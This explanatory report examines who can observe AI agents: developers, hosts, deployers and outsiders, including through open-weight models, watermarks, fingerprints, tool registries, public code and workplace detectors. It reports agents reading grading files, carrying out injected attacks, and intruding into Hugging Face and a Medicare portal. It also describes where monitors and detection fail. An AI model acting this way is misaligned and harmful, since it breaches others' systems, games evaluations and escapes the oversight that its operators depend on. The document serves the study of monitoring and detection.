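The evaluation mostly tested whether the system-level record is useful, and did not measure how often an agent's own log leaves something out. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 benchmark tasks three times each with three models: one closed model from OpenAI and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. All used Codex, OpenAI's open-source scaffold. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task resembled one another more than did the runs in a set that included a different task.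 The researchers chose the different task to be as unlike the first as possible, which made the sets easier to tell apart.

They then examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which the model had passed all the tests in all three runs. In 16 of them (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant web service. In six, all with DeepSeek's model, the agent read the files used for grading. In 15 (17%), the agent reached the result without using some or all of the guidance supplied with the task. A check of the final result would miss this behaviour, but the figures don't measure how much activity is missing from the agents' logs. Some of the flagged behaviour was logged. One agent's irrelevant web search, for example, appears in its log as an ordinary command.

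A separate test covered five kinds of attack through tampered instructions. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that included one, and AgentSpy's rules detected 14 of these. The rules raised no alerts in the seven runs where the agent didn't carry out the attack, or in 25 runs without one. All four misses involved a script that changed a setting inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. The system-level record is fuller than the agent's log, but someone still has to decide which entries matter.

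Deployers could adopt this kind of monitoring without slowing their agents much. Tests showed no significant slowdown, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. The tests used a single scaffold and benchmark tasks in a controlled environment, and an agent working on a programmer's own laptop would be harder to isolate. The record also covers only what happens on the machine. In the invented run, it would have included every file that the ninety calls touched and a connection to the email service, but not whether the customer received the message.

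### What outsiders see

The owner of a website or online service may not know that a visitor is an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of their 30 products publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six of the 30 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Even a signature would identify only the product, not who had set the task.

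In July 2026, an outsider detected an agent before the company that ran it did. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and that the company had informed law enforcement. From a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline and identified the credentials the intruder had touched. But it did not know which model the agents used, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

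The agents were OpenAI's and were working on an internal test of the company's models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11 and 12 July. A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company's investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact (OpenAI, 2026). According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident.

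OpenAI was the model developer, the inference host and the deployer, so no division between companies kept the information from it. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent communicating in ways it should not and gaining forbidden access to the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that finding was. A company can hold all the records of a run and still fail to put them together in time. Hugging Face could see only the effects on its own systems, but it was monitoring them.

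Hugging Face also used agents in its investigation, and few others could have seen what they did. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran its analysis agents on its own infrastructure using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. No model provider received the agents' requests, and the public knows about the agents only because Hugging Face wrote about them.

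In the Australian case, the order of discovery was reversed. An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts this in the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, which time zones could explain. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

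OpenAI learned of the episode from a later review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon and began checking the claim on 14 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI attributed the gap between its discovery and its email to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

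Information Age's timeline has no entry for the Australian government in the twelve weeks between the intrusion and the email. The agency operated the portal and could have checked its servers for traces of the visit, but it apparently had no reason to look. Australia's deputy prime minister called the agent's contact with three other government websites "entirely normal". According to the timeline, though, the agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Without the developer's record of the task, a website's owner would find it hard to tell an agent searching for public figures from one looking for a way around a refusal.

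Neither case shows how often outsiders notice agents. Both became public because one of the parties found the activity and decided to disclose it, and unnoticed intrusions would not appear among such cases. Both also involved a developer's own test agents, for which a single company held the records. If a customer's agent had done the same things, the records might have been split among a scaffold maker, several hosts and a deployer with good reason to keep quiet.

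The table shows what each party could see if it kept records and examined them.

| Party | Tool calls | Whole runs | Approvals | Effects | Other models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Those its models request on its own servers | Rarely, unless it also makes the scaffold or hosts the session | Only traces in the requests | Only results that the scaffold sends back | No, apart from text carried over in a request |
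| Maker of a hosted scaffold | All those in its product | Yes, within its product | Those given in its product, if it records the clicks | Results returned to the agent | Yes |
| Maker of a scaffold that contacts the host directly | Only through telemetry | Only through telemetry | Only through telemetry | Little or nothing | Only through telemetry |
| Deployer | All those its logs contain | Yes, including several agents on one task | Yes, including later reviews | Most of those on its own systems, though scripts may need system-level records | Yes |
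| Affected outsider | Only the actions that reach its systems | No | No | Those on its own systems, if it notices them | No |

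## Who can see agents that run on open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody with suitable hardware can host the model, including the deployer. The weights are a very large file of numbers, which a free program such as llama.cpp or vLLM can load and use to answer requests without contacting the developer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for a compressed version of an agent model from August 2026, explains how to download a 16.8-gigabyte file, start a server on the same machine and point a scaffold at it. After that, the model works without a network connection.

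A developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, investigate abuse, cut off a customer and update the safeguards. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it loses each of these powers over a downloaded copy. Another party can compress the copy, strip out its safety training, build it into an agent with tools and pass it on without the developer ever finding out. That paper opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models, but people who favour open release describe the loss in similar terms. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that no central point remains through which a developer could observe how people use, adapt or redistribute a model. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

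A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and cannot recall. Platforms such as Hugging Face can make copies harder to find by deleting a model from their pages. Developers can publish corrections, but they cannot guarantee that users will adopt them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This also limits reporting, because if a developer later published a version that counted its own tool calls, people could keep using the old one.

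### Four ways to run the same weights

Open weights can still leave a record with an outside company. Whether they do depends on where the model runs.

Some developers publish a model's weights and also run the model for paying customers. Thinking Machines, an American company, did both with its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The weights are on Hugging Face, and customers can also adapt the model on Tinker, the company's own service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes that the provider of a service like Tinker can monitor usage and revoke access. An agent that uses the developer's interface is about as visible as one built on a closed model. The developer holds the requests and has the same difficulty joining them into runs that Anthropic had. Its figures would be a poor guide to the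 model's other agents, because a customer who objects to monitoring can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

When a commercial host runs an open-weight model, the requests go to a company that did not train it. NVIDIA, for example, offers Muse Glimmer as a trial service under its own terms and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. NVIDIA receives the prompts, and Meta does not. A host can try to link requests by customer account and shared conversation history, but summaries, subagents and shared credentials cause errors, as they do for any provider. Because many companies can host the same open weights, a gateway may also send parts of the same run to different hosts, a problem that a closed model's developer seldom has. Each host then has only a fragment, and only the gateway or the deployer could reassemble the run.

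A company can instead rent servers in a private cloud and install the model there, which takes a command or two with vLLM. The company is then its own inference host, and any request log is on machines it controls. The cloud provider bills for the servers and can see that they are busy, but it does not need to process the prompts. If the provider operates the model for the customer, it is a commercial host like NVIDIA.

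This arrangement can leave the deployer better informed than a customer of a closed model. Some closed providers encrypt the model's reasoning, but the server Meta describes returns Muse Glimmer's reasoning in a field beside the answer. The deployer could store that reasoning with the tool results and approvals and give each run its own number, but outsiders would get none of these records. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control. It describes traffic to inference providers' addresses as the most reliable structural point of detection available, but an agent whose model runs beside it in a private network sends no such traffic. The paper concludes that outsiders can detect less as agents move from cloud services towards fully local operation. Its methods have not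 yet been tested on a confirmed case of lost control.

The last case is a personal machine. Meta designed Muse Glimmer for agents on consumer hardware, and the smallest version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. By Meta's own measurements, compression lowers that version's scores by an average of 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks. With a small helper model that drafts text in advance, it produces about 233 tokens a second on a high-end NVIDIA card and 50 on an Apple M5 Max. That is roughly 500 words every 3 seconds on the NVIDIA card and every 13 seconds on the M5 Max, which is fast enough for an agent to do a good deal of work.

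Meta's page includes settings for the scaffolds OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Pi. The Pi settings give the user's own computer as the model's address and "none" as the access key. A commercial host needs keys to tell its customers apart, but here the user is the only customer. The records are just what the server prints and what the scaffold saves, and the user can delete both.

| Where the weights run | Who receives the requests | Who could link them into a run | What the weights' developer receives |
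|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The developer | The deployer; the developer, with errors | The requests |
| Commercial host | The host, and any gateway in front of it | The deployer; the host or gateway for its share, with errors | Nothing |
| Company's private cloud | The company | The company | Nothing |
| Personal machine | Its owner | Its owner, from saved sessions | Nothing |

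A hosted scaffold such as Cursor can add its maker as another observer in the third row.

### Copies under new names

Releasing weights also makes it hard to know whose model an agent uses, because people can make new model files from downloaded models and give them any name. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples. Quantization stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging, and distillation trains one model on the output of another.

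In the simplest cases, only the model's name differs. *Optime 30B*, a model page by arpecious on Hugging Face, reproduces Meta's description of Muse Glimmer, including the credit to Meta's laboratory, and mentions no changes to the model. The origin is easy to find because the uploader left Meta's text in place, but that text can be lost once somebody downloads the file. Meta's sample command for llama.cpp sets the model's name with an option the user types, so a server's log could record Muse Glimmer as "Optime", "office-assistant" or anything else.

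Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name a model's parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the field is optional and unverified, and that more than 60% of models on the platform state no parentage. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) still relies on this field to trace descendants of about 1,500 leading open models. The report leaves out versions repackaged for local use because they would inflate its count of real adaptations, but those are the files that people run on personal machines.

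Companies also sell agents without naming the model they run on. When Cognition, an American company, launched a coding model called SWE-1.5, it referred only to "a leading base model" with an open licence. When users asked the tool about itself, its answers pointed to the GLM series, and GLM's developer, now called Z.AI, suggested that SWE-1.5 might descend from GLM 4.6, according to Maruccia's *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*. After users spotted references to Kimi in Cursor's model Composer 2, Cursor confirmed that it came from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

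Other companies have disclosed more. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, published technical details of Tenet, a model it built by training Kimi K3 for about two months on some 1,750 simulated legal tasks, according to 吴 (2026), *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

It is unclear who developed Composer 2. Moonshot trained the original model, but a Cursor executive said publicly that the original accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into the final model. Tse and colleagues note that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Applying that test requires facts about the training that the company may not disclose. Inkling is related to Kimi K2.5 even more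 loosely. Its developer trained it partly on data that Kimi K2.5 generated, but the two models share no weights.

Someone may still be able to monitor an open-weight model after it is released under another name. Cursor, for example, can follow Composer's runs inside its own editor. But if a fault in Kimi K2.5 led agents to delete files, the accidents would appear under Composer 2, Composer 2.5 and any other products built on the same weights. Nobody could work out a failure rate for Kimi K2.5 without knowing which products to include. A correction from Moonshot would help only the companies that adopted it.

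### Indirect signals

Developers cannot directly watch downloaded copies of their models, so Tse and colleagues collect five kinds of indirect evidence. They want it mainly to catch misuse, and it would provide much less of the information an activity report needs.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. A language model chooses each token from a set of likely candidates, and a watermark biases those choices according to a secret rule. Anyone who knows the rule can test whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce. A company that hosts a model can apply the rule in its own software, but a person who runs open weights can switch such software off, so the pattern has to be part of the weights. A website could then test the comments it receives for signs of a particular model, and a mail service could do the same with the messages it delivers.

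Such a test would identify text, but it would not show whether an agent or a person using a chatbot had sent it, or whether anyone had approved it. It would also miss most of what agents do. In the invented run about Swiss francs, the ninety calls that edited and tested the code sent no text to any outsider except the host.

Ordinary modifications also weaken the pattern. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which fine-tuning, merging, quantization or pruning (deleting parts of a model) could make current watermarks undetectable. *OpenStamp* (2026), which tests watermarks for open models, describes one that stays strong in general text after instruction fine-tuning but fades when the model is following instructions, as agents do nearly all the time. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports some progress against merging. With its method, merging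 a fine-tuned copy with a specially prepared version of the model recovered part of the signal that fine-tuning had weakened. Distillation remains a problem, as do several modifications in a row.

Even an undamaged watermark would be a poor way to count a model's messages. Researchers commonly report the share of watermarked texts a detector finds when it wrongly flags 1% of other texts. Suppose a website receives a million messages, of which 1,000 come from the watermarked model, and the detector finds 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the rest, so more than nine in ten flags are false. The site could subtract the expected false alarms, but if the true error rate on its messages were 1.1%, it would expect 10,989 false alarms, more than the 10,890 flags it counted. It therefore could not tell whether it had received a thousand watermarked messages or none.

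Fingerprints identify a model rather than its output. Some developers train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and models derived from it may keep this behavior. Other fingerprints need no preparation, because training leaves patterns in the weights that fine-tuning only partly changes. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares weights to distinguish models with independent origins from models that belong to the same series or share a base model.

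Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a published model, whereas a full download of a mid-sized model can take 15 gigabytes. It compares the sample with a library of known base models and gives no answer when the evidence is weak. It can also work out how much each parent contributed to a merged model. If a model is 60% one parent and 40% another, each sampled number is close to a 60:40 mixture of the parents' numbers. This is an advance, because Casper and colleagues had listed merged models among the unsolved cases. But the public family tree that Bin Adil and Aamir inferred covers 55 models, and Casper and colleagues estimate that charting a whole platform with existing methods would take millions of comparisons.

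These comparisons show where a published file came from, but not how much anyone uses it. They also require the model's weights. Cursor does not have to publish the weights for Composer, so an outsider would have to question the model through the product, as its users in effect did. When a company fine-tunes a model for its own staff, outsiders can neither get the weights nor use a product to question the model.

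The framework's third signal comes from publicly hosted copies. Researchers and platforms can search Hugging Face, GitHub or China's ModelScope for variants of a model, see which ones are advertised as lacking safeguards, and follow what happens to them. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A sudden increase in variants built for web browsing or computer control would suggest that people were building such agents. But platforms only have records of uploads and downloads. One download can supply a large private deployment, as Lambert and Brand point out, while automated software tests may download the same small model repeatedly. Copies that nobody re-uploads do not appear at all, and re-uploaded variants often lose the original's restrictions on use.

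Developers can also infer how people use open models from what they see on closed systems. If a provider finds customers using its agents for a new kind of fraud, people are probably attempting the same fraud with open models of similar ability. This can suggest what kinds of abuse to expect, but not how much. Even the kinds may differ, since people a provider has blocked have a reason to move to a downloaded model, and more careful abusers may have started there. The inference is weaker for ordinary activity. Developers can't apply Anthropic's 73% figure for human involvement to open models, because users may reserve cheap open models for long stretches of routine work that they supervise less closely.

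The last of the five is shared warnings, in which a host, platform or victim that detects an incident tells the others, who then check their own records. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI could identify the agents because it held their records. If the intruders had run downloaded weights on their own hardware, no AI company would have had records to check, even if every one had been warned.

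Tse and colleagues accept that these indirect techniques "do not close the visibility gap" and may only reveal kinds of misuse. They call methods for monitoring models after release underdeveloped. Their framework also leaves out some agent activity because it applies only to open models near the frontier of capability. Meta built Muse Glimmer for agents but does not count it as one of these models.

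### What developers say about monitoring

The developers of the most popular open models have said little about tracing them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model descriptions of the ten most downloaded model families of January to October 2025, one per organisation, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They found no mention of watermarks, fingerprints or any other provenance technique, or of a staged release. The companies may have done unreported work, but an outsider would have no published watermark to look for.

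Meta's description of Muse Glimmer, in the copy that arpecious posted, leaves most of the responsibility with whoever uses the model. Meta asks developers to do their own safety testing and recommends extra protections for agents, such as having a person confirm irreversible actions. Comments and bug reports go to Meta's Hugging Face page. The description contains no plan for monitoring use. If an agent running on Muse Glimmer deletes the wrong folder on somebody's laptop, Meta will hear of it only if someone reports it.

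In its statement on Inkling, Thinking Machines calls the release of weights irreversible and proposes to widen access in steps, from a small group to monitored public access to open weights, so that it can study how people misuse a model while it can still see them. It does not claim to be able to observe downloaded copies. Because anyone can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, the company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with them before release. These versions performed no better on dangerous tasks than existing open models, which is a reason to worry less about unseen use, though the tests don't show how people use downloaded copies.

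Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the framework it helped to write, selected security partners tested the model first, and wider access through an interface followed. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the interface stage, it could have recorded how customers' agents behaved on the model, and a developer can learn more the longer such a stage lasts. The evidence would still come from people willing to use a monitored service, and once the weights came out, it would no longer cover everyone using the model.

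## Can agents be counted without anyone reporting them?

Researchers can count some agents without anyone's cooperation, because agents leave traces outside the records of the companies involved. People install tools for agents from public libraries, agents' changes appear in public code, their processes run on office computers, and many send requests across a network. Some of these traces look the same wherever the model runs, so counts based on them can include agents built on downloaded weights, which the weights' developers cannot observe. But each count covers only agents that leave one kind of trace where somebody looks for it. An agent that works on private files on a home computer, with tools its owner wrote, may leave no such trace.

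### Tool registries

Many agents get extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as searching a calendar or sending an email, to any compatible scaffold. Developers have published thousands of MCP servers for others to install. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses these servers to estimate what kinds of work agents do.

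Stein collected servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. After removing duplicates and unpopular entries, Stein used an AI model to discard anything that was not a working server with clearly described tools. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools. The model also sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the model's type labels.

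Software development and other IT work made up 67% of the tools. To estimate use, Stein matched servers to monthly download figures from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install packages. Servers mainly for software and IT work received 90% of the downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the increase.

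But these figures measure installations, so a tool installed once counts the same whether an agent calls it 10,000 times or never. Stein also credits each installation of a server to every tool on it. If a browser server lists clicking, typing and scrolling as separate tools, each installation counts as three uses of action tools. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that act, but it doesn't show that 65% of agents' tool calls were actions.

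Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download figures. These figures leave out servers that run remotely, copies that companies keep on their own systems, and the ready-made connections in chat apps. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. They probably overrepresent programmers, since IT tools account for 90% of downloads but 80% of usage in Smithery's counts, which include some remote servers. Roughly half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, but PyPI has mostly Western users, and the location is that of the computer that fetched the package, which may be a rented server.

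The study also leaves out private tools and tools built into a scaffold. In the invented run about Swiss francs, the agent made ninety calls to edit files and run tests. If the tools it used were built into the scaffold, Stein's data would not include them. The email tool might appear as a single installation from months earlier.

General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, but it is hard to tell from downloads what people use them for. Someone who installs a browser tool may use it to compare train times or to file a tax return. The purpose of a narrow tool is clearer. Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and tracked these servers in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. A registry can also give early warning of new uses. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December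 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools.

Stein expects the method to stop working if agents begin to write their own tools as they need them. Some agents already help write the tools that other agents install. Stein looked for signs of AI assistance in the marks that coding agents leave in a project's files and history, and found that the share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

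### Public code

GitHub stores a project as a series of commits, which are saved changes with an author and a message. Some coding agents list themselves as a commit's co-author. Others propose changes from a branch (a separate working copy of the code) whose name follows a recognisable pattern. Programmers also store instructions for an agent in files with standard names, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code.

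Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects for traces of 63 agents, using 196 rules. Each project had at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity, and was not a copy of another project. By 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects either contained agent files or had a setting that kept such files out of the public copy. Another 12,951 had neither, but had commits or proposals that bore an agent's mark. Together, these projects made up 22.2% of the sample.

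Robbes and colleagues' higher estimate of 28.7% allows for projects where agents leave no marks. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had marked commits. If the same share holds for agent-using projects without agent files, then the 12,951 found through marked commits alone represent about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives 36,687. This is a simple form of estimation from overlapping lists, and the researchers call the result a very rough approximation. People who keep agent files out of a project may also be less likely to leave marks on their commits, in which case even 28.7% is too low.

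When a mark is present, it is reliable. Two researchers checked about 400 of each type of flagged item (files, commits and proposals) and found that 0.5% to 1% were clear mistakes. A missing mark is much weaker evidence, because some agents never sign their work, others let the user turn the signature off, and some programmers review what the agent wrote and commit it under their own names. Robbes and colleagues examined 500 projects in which the share of commits with agent marks had dropped from the highest levels to zero. Half of them had added or changed an agent instruction file after the drop, so many had probably kept using agents.

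The method might also overstate use. One file left over from an experiment is enough to count a project as an adopter, and a programmer may have rewritten most of a commit that an agent signed. Among projects with visible agent files, 34.6% had no commits with an agent's mark, while in 18.8% more than a fifth of commits had one. The estimate of 22.2% to 28.7% is a share of projects and does not show how much of their code agents wrote. Robbes and colleagues still consider an undercount more likely overall.

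The estimates also go out of date within months. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), estimated that 15% to 19% of projects had traces of agents in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) repeated the February analysis in early April 2026, and the estimate had risen to between 26.5% and 32.9%. For 12,794 projects created after the end of August 2025, the same rules gave an estimate of 71.8% to 76.2%.

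The new projects had to meet the same minimum size, which probably raises their figure. A project that gains 5,000 lines and 100 commits within a few months is more likely to have had an agent's help than one that grows slowly. Many of the new projects also make tools for AI agents, and their programmers probably use agents themselves. The figure describes young public projects that grew quickly and attracted some attention, not new software in general.

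Neither sample includes private code, so the invoicing company's repair would be missing from both. Robbes and colleagues suspect that companies use agents more than volunteers do, because employers can pay for them. Agent files were about 42% more common in the public projects of 20 leading organisations than in the whole sample, though this doesn't show what those organisations do in their private code.

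Even in a public project, a commit records only the result of an agent's work. Ninety tool calls may produce a single commit, and the mark that identifies it as an agent's does not show how many steps a person approved. The mark usually comes from the scaffold, so it may not identify the model either. This helps in measuring coverage, because an agent that uses a self-hosted model can leave the same mark as one that uses a commercial host.

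### Company computers

An employer can look for agents on its own machines. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans a Windows computer every hour. It checks which programs are running, what they are connected to, what is installed and how it is configured, but it does not read conversations. If it finds a tool the employer has not approved, it shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge.

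Canale and Soulis argue that a program's behaviour alone cannot separate an agent from ordinary software. They distinguish a running program's behaviour, such as the other programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections, from its identities, meaning which product it is and which services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave the same but have different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both twins the same answer, so if one is an agent and the other is not, it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

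A script that contacts a model every five seconds and runs a command each time behaves the same way as ordinary automation that contacts a software package registry instead. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot tell these two apart, but real agents and real automation may differ in ways that a better detector could use. For example, a model's answer usually arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs a command soon after the answer ends. Canale and Soulis accept this possibility, and they tested only simple behavioural rules.

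Agent Detector therefore combines behaviour with identity. It uses a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI service addresses. If a program is connected to one of these services and runs commands, the detector reports a probable agent. It can therefore recognise a home-made script that is on no product list.

The researchers tested the detector on one laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, which contacted AI services without valid keys and, in most cases, ran harmless commands. They added three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server on its own, and nine harmless workloads. These nine were three behavioural twins, five common programming tasks, and one program with a setting that had caused a false alarm in an earlier version of the detector. They ran everything five times and counted a program as flagged if a method caught it in most of the runs. For comparison,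 they tried a list of product names and two behavioural rules. Both rules flagged programs that had a secure internet connection and ran commands, but the narrower rule applied only to common programming languages and similar tools.

| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| List of product names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
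| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found the three components. But a perfect score on only 12 agents is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, the lower bound of the researchers' 95% confidence interval. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank the methods, but that it shows which kinds of evidence fail in which cases.

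The perfect score has other weaknesses. The researchers corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases, so those cases no longer test it independently. Two of the 12 agents were detected in only three of the five runs. Every scan took place within seconds of the agent starting, when its traces were easiest to find. The detector can lose track of a connection to some AI services after one to five minutes, because those services share addresses with unrelated websites. It also missed all three extra cases that the researchers built to test known limits, such as an agent that had finished before the scan.

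These problems matter more for counting agents than for finding an unapproved tool once. In another test, the researchers scanned 40 times at random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, and detected it 15 times (38%, confidence interval 23% to 54%). At that rate, hourly scans would detect a 90-minute run about half the time, because they would check only once or twice during the run. A five-minute run would usually fall between scans. A count from hourly scans would therefore include many of the long runs but few of the short ones.

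The scans could also count tools that nobody is using. On the first author's computer, the detector found all nine AI tools the researchers expected. With administrator rights, it also found two background services that run whether or not anyone is using the AI apps they belong to. Canale and Soulis recommend counting such services separately.

This method can find some agents that use self-hosted models. In the test, the detector found a simulated model server on the laptop and the agent that used it, though neither sent anything to an outside AI service. But the employer runs the scan, so the public sees the results only if the employer publishes them, and the scan doesn't cover home computers. Canale and Soulis propose a field study that would run the detector silently on a pilot population for a few weeks and report only total counts. The study could show how common unapproved agents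 are and what share of them are home-made.

For now, the available figures come mainly from companies and surveys. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. That fits the growth in downloads that Stein found, but an installed server may be idle, and developers are probably far more likely than other employees to have one.

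### Public evidence and network traffic

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from publicly available information. In a study of AI systems that escape human control, written for Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues used 14 interviews and existing research to rank 12 kinds of evidence by how feasible they are to collect and how much they would help.

Only two kinds of evidence were rated high for both ease of collection and value. One is conversations and logs in which users show an AI system disobeying or manipulating them. The other is output that does far more than the task requires or shows more skill than the goal would seem to need. Public code and incident databases were rated easy to collect but of medium value. Activity at a pace no human could sustain was rated low in value because it is easy to imitate.

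Researchers have already used public conversations to count incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that they can collect such evidence without access to secret information or help from AI companies, sometimes within minutes of an incident. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the UK think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, identified 698 credible incidents of AI systems doing such things as ignoring instructions or deceiving users. The incidents came from more than 183,000 transcripts shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number was 4.9 times higher in the last month than in the first.

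The 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this is not a failure rate for agents, because the sample contains only conversations that users chose to publish. People are more likely to share a conversation when something strange happens, and many never share one. An agent that sorts invoices all night without trouble would almost never appear in the sample. The monthly rise could reflect worse behaviour, more use or more sharing, and the number of incidents alone is not enough to separate these causes.

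Bollinger and colleagues favour traffic to inference hosts as a structural signal because they expect the most capable agents to send every step of their reasoning through a few cloud providers. But they rate the feasibility of this evidence as only medium, and they found that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic.

Their paper divides agents into four deployment types: cloud-hosted agents in companies, agents embedded in subscription software, hybrid agents, and fully local, self-hosted agents. A hybrid agent's software typically runs on the user's machine while the model runs elsewhere. The table shows who could observe requests to the model in each case.

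| Deployment type | Where the requests go | Who could observe them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted in a company | To a model in the same cloud or at another host | The cloud company and the host |
| Embedded in subscription software | From the software company's servers to a host | The software company and the host |
| Hybrid | From the user's machine to a remote host | The host and whoever runs the user's network |
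| Fully local | Nowhere outside the machine | The user |

The signal is most useful for hybrid agents, because a company can see when an office laptop contacts an AI service. With embedded agents, the customer's network shows only a connection to the subscription software. A cloud-hosted agent may use a model in the same cloud, so its requests might never cross the public internet.

The most capable agents that run on closed models depend on a few cloud providers. But the hosts of those models already receive the agents' requests and can learn more from them than anyone watching the network. Traffic monitoring is most useful when a host keeps no records or won't share them, and even then it cannot show what the agent did.

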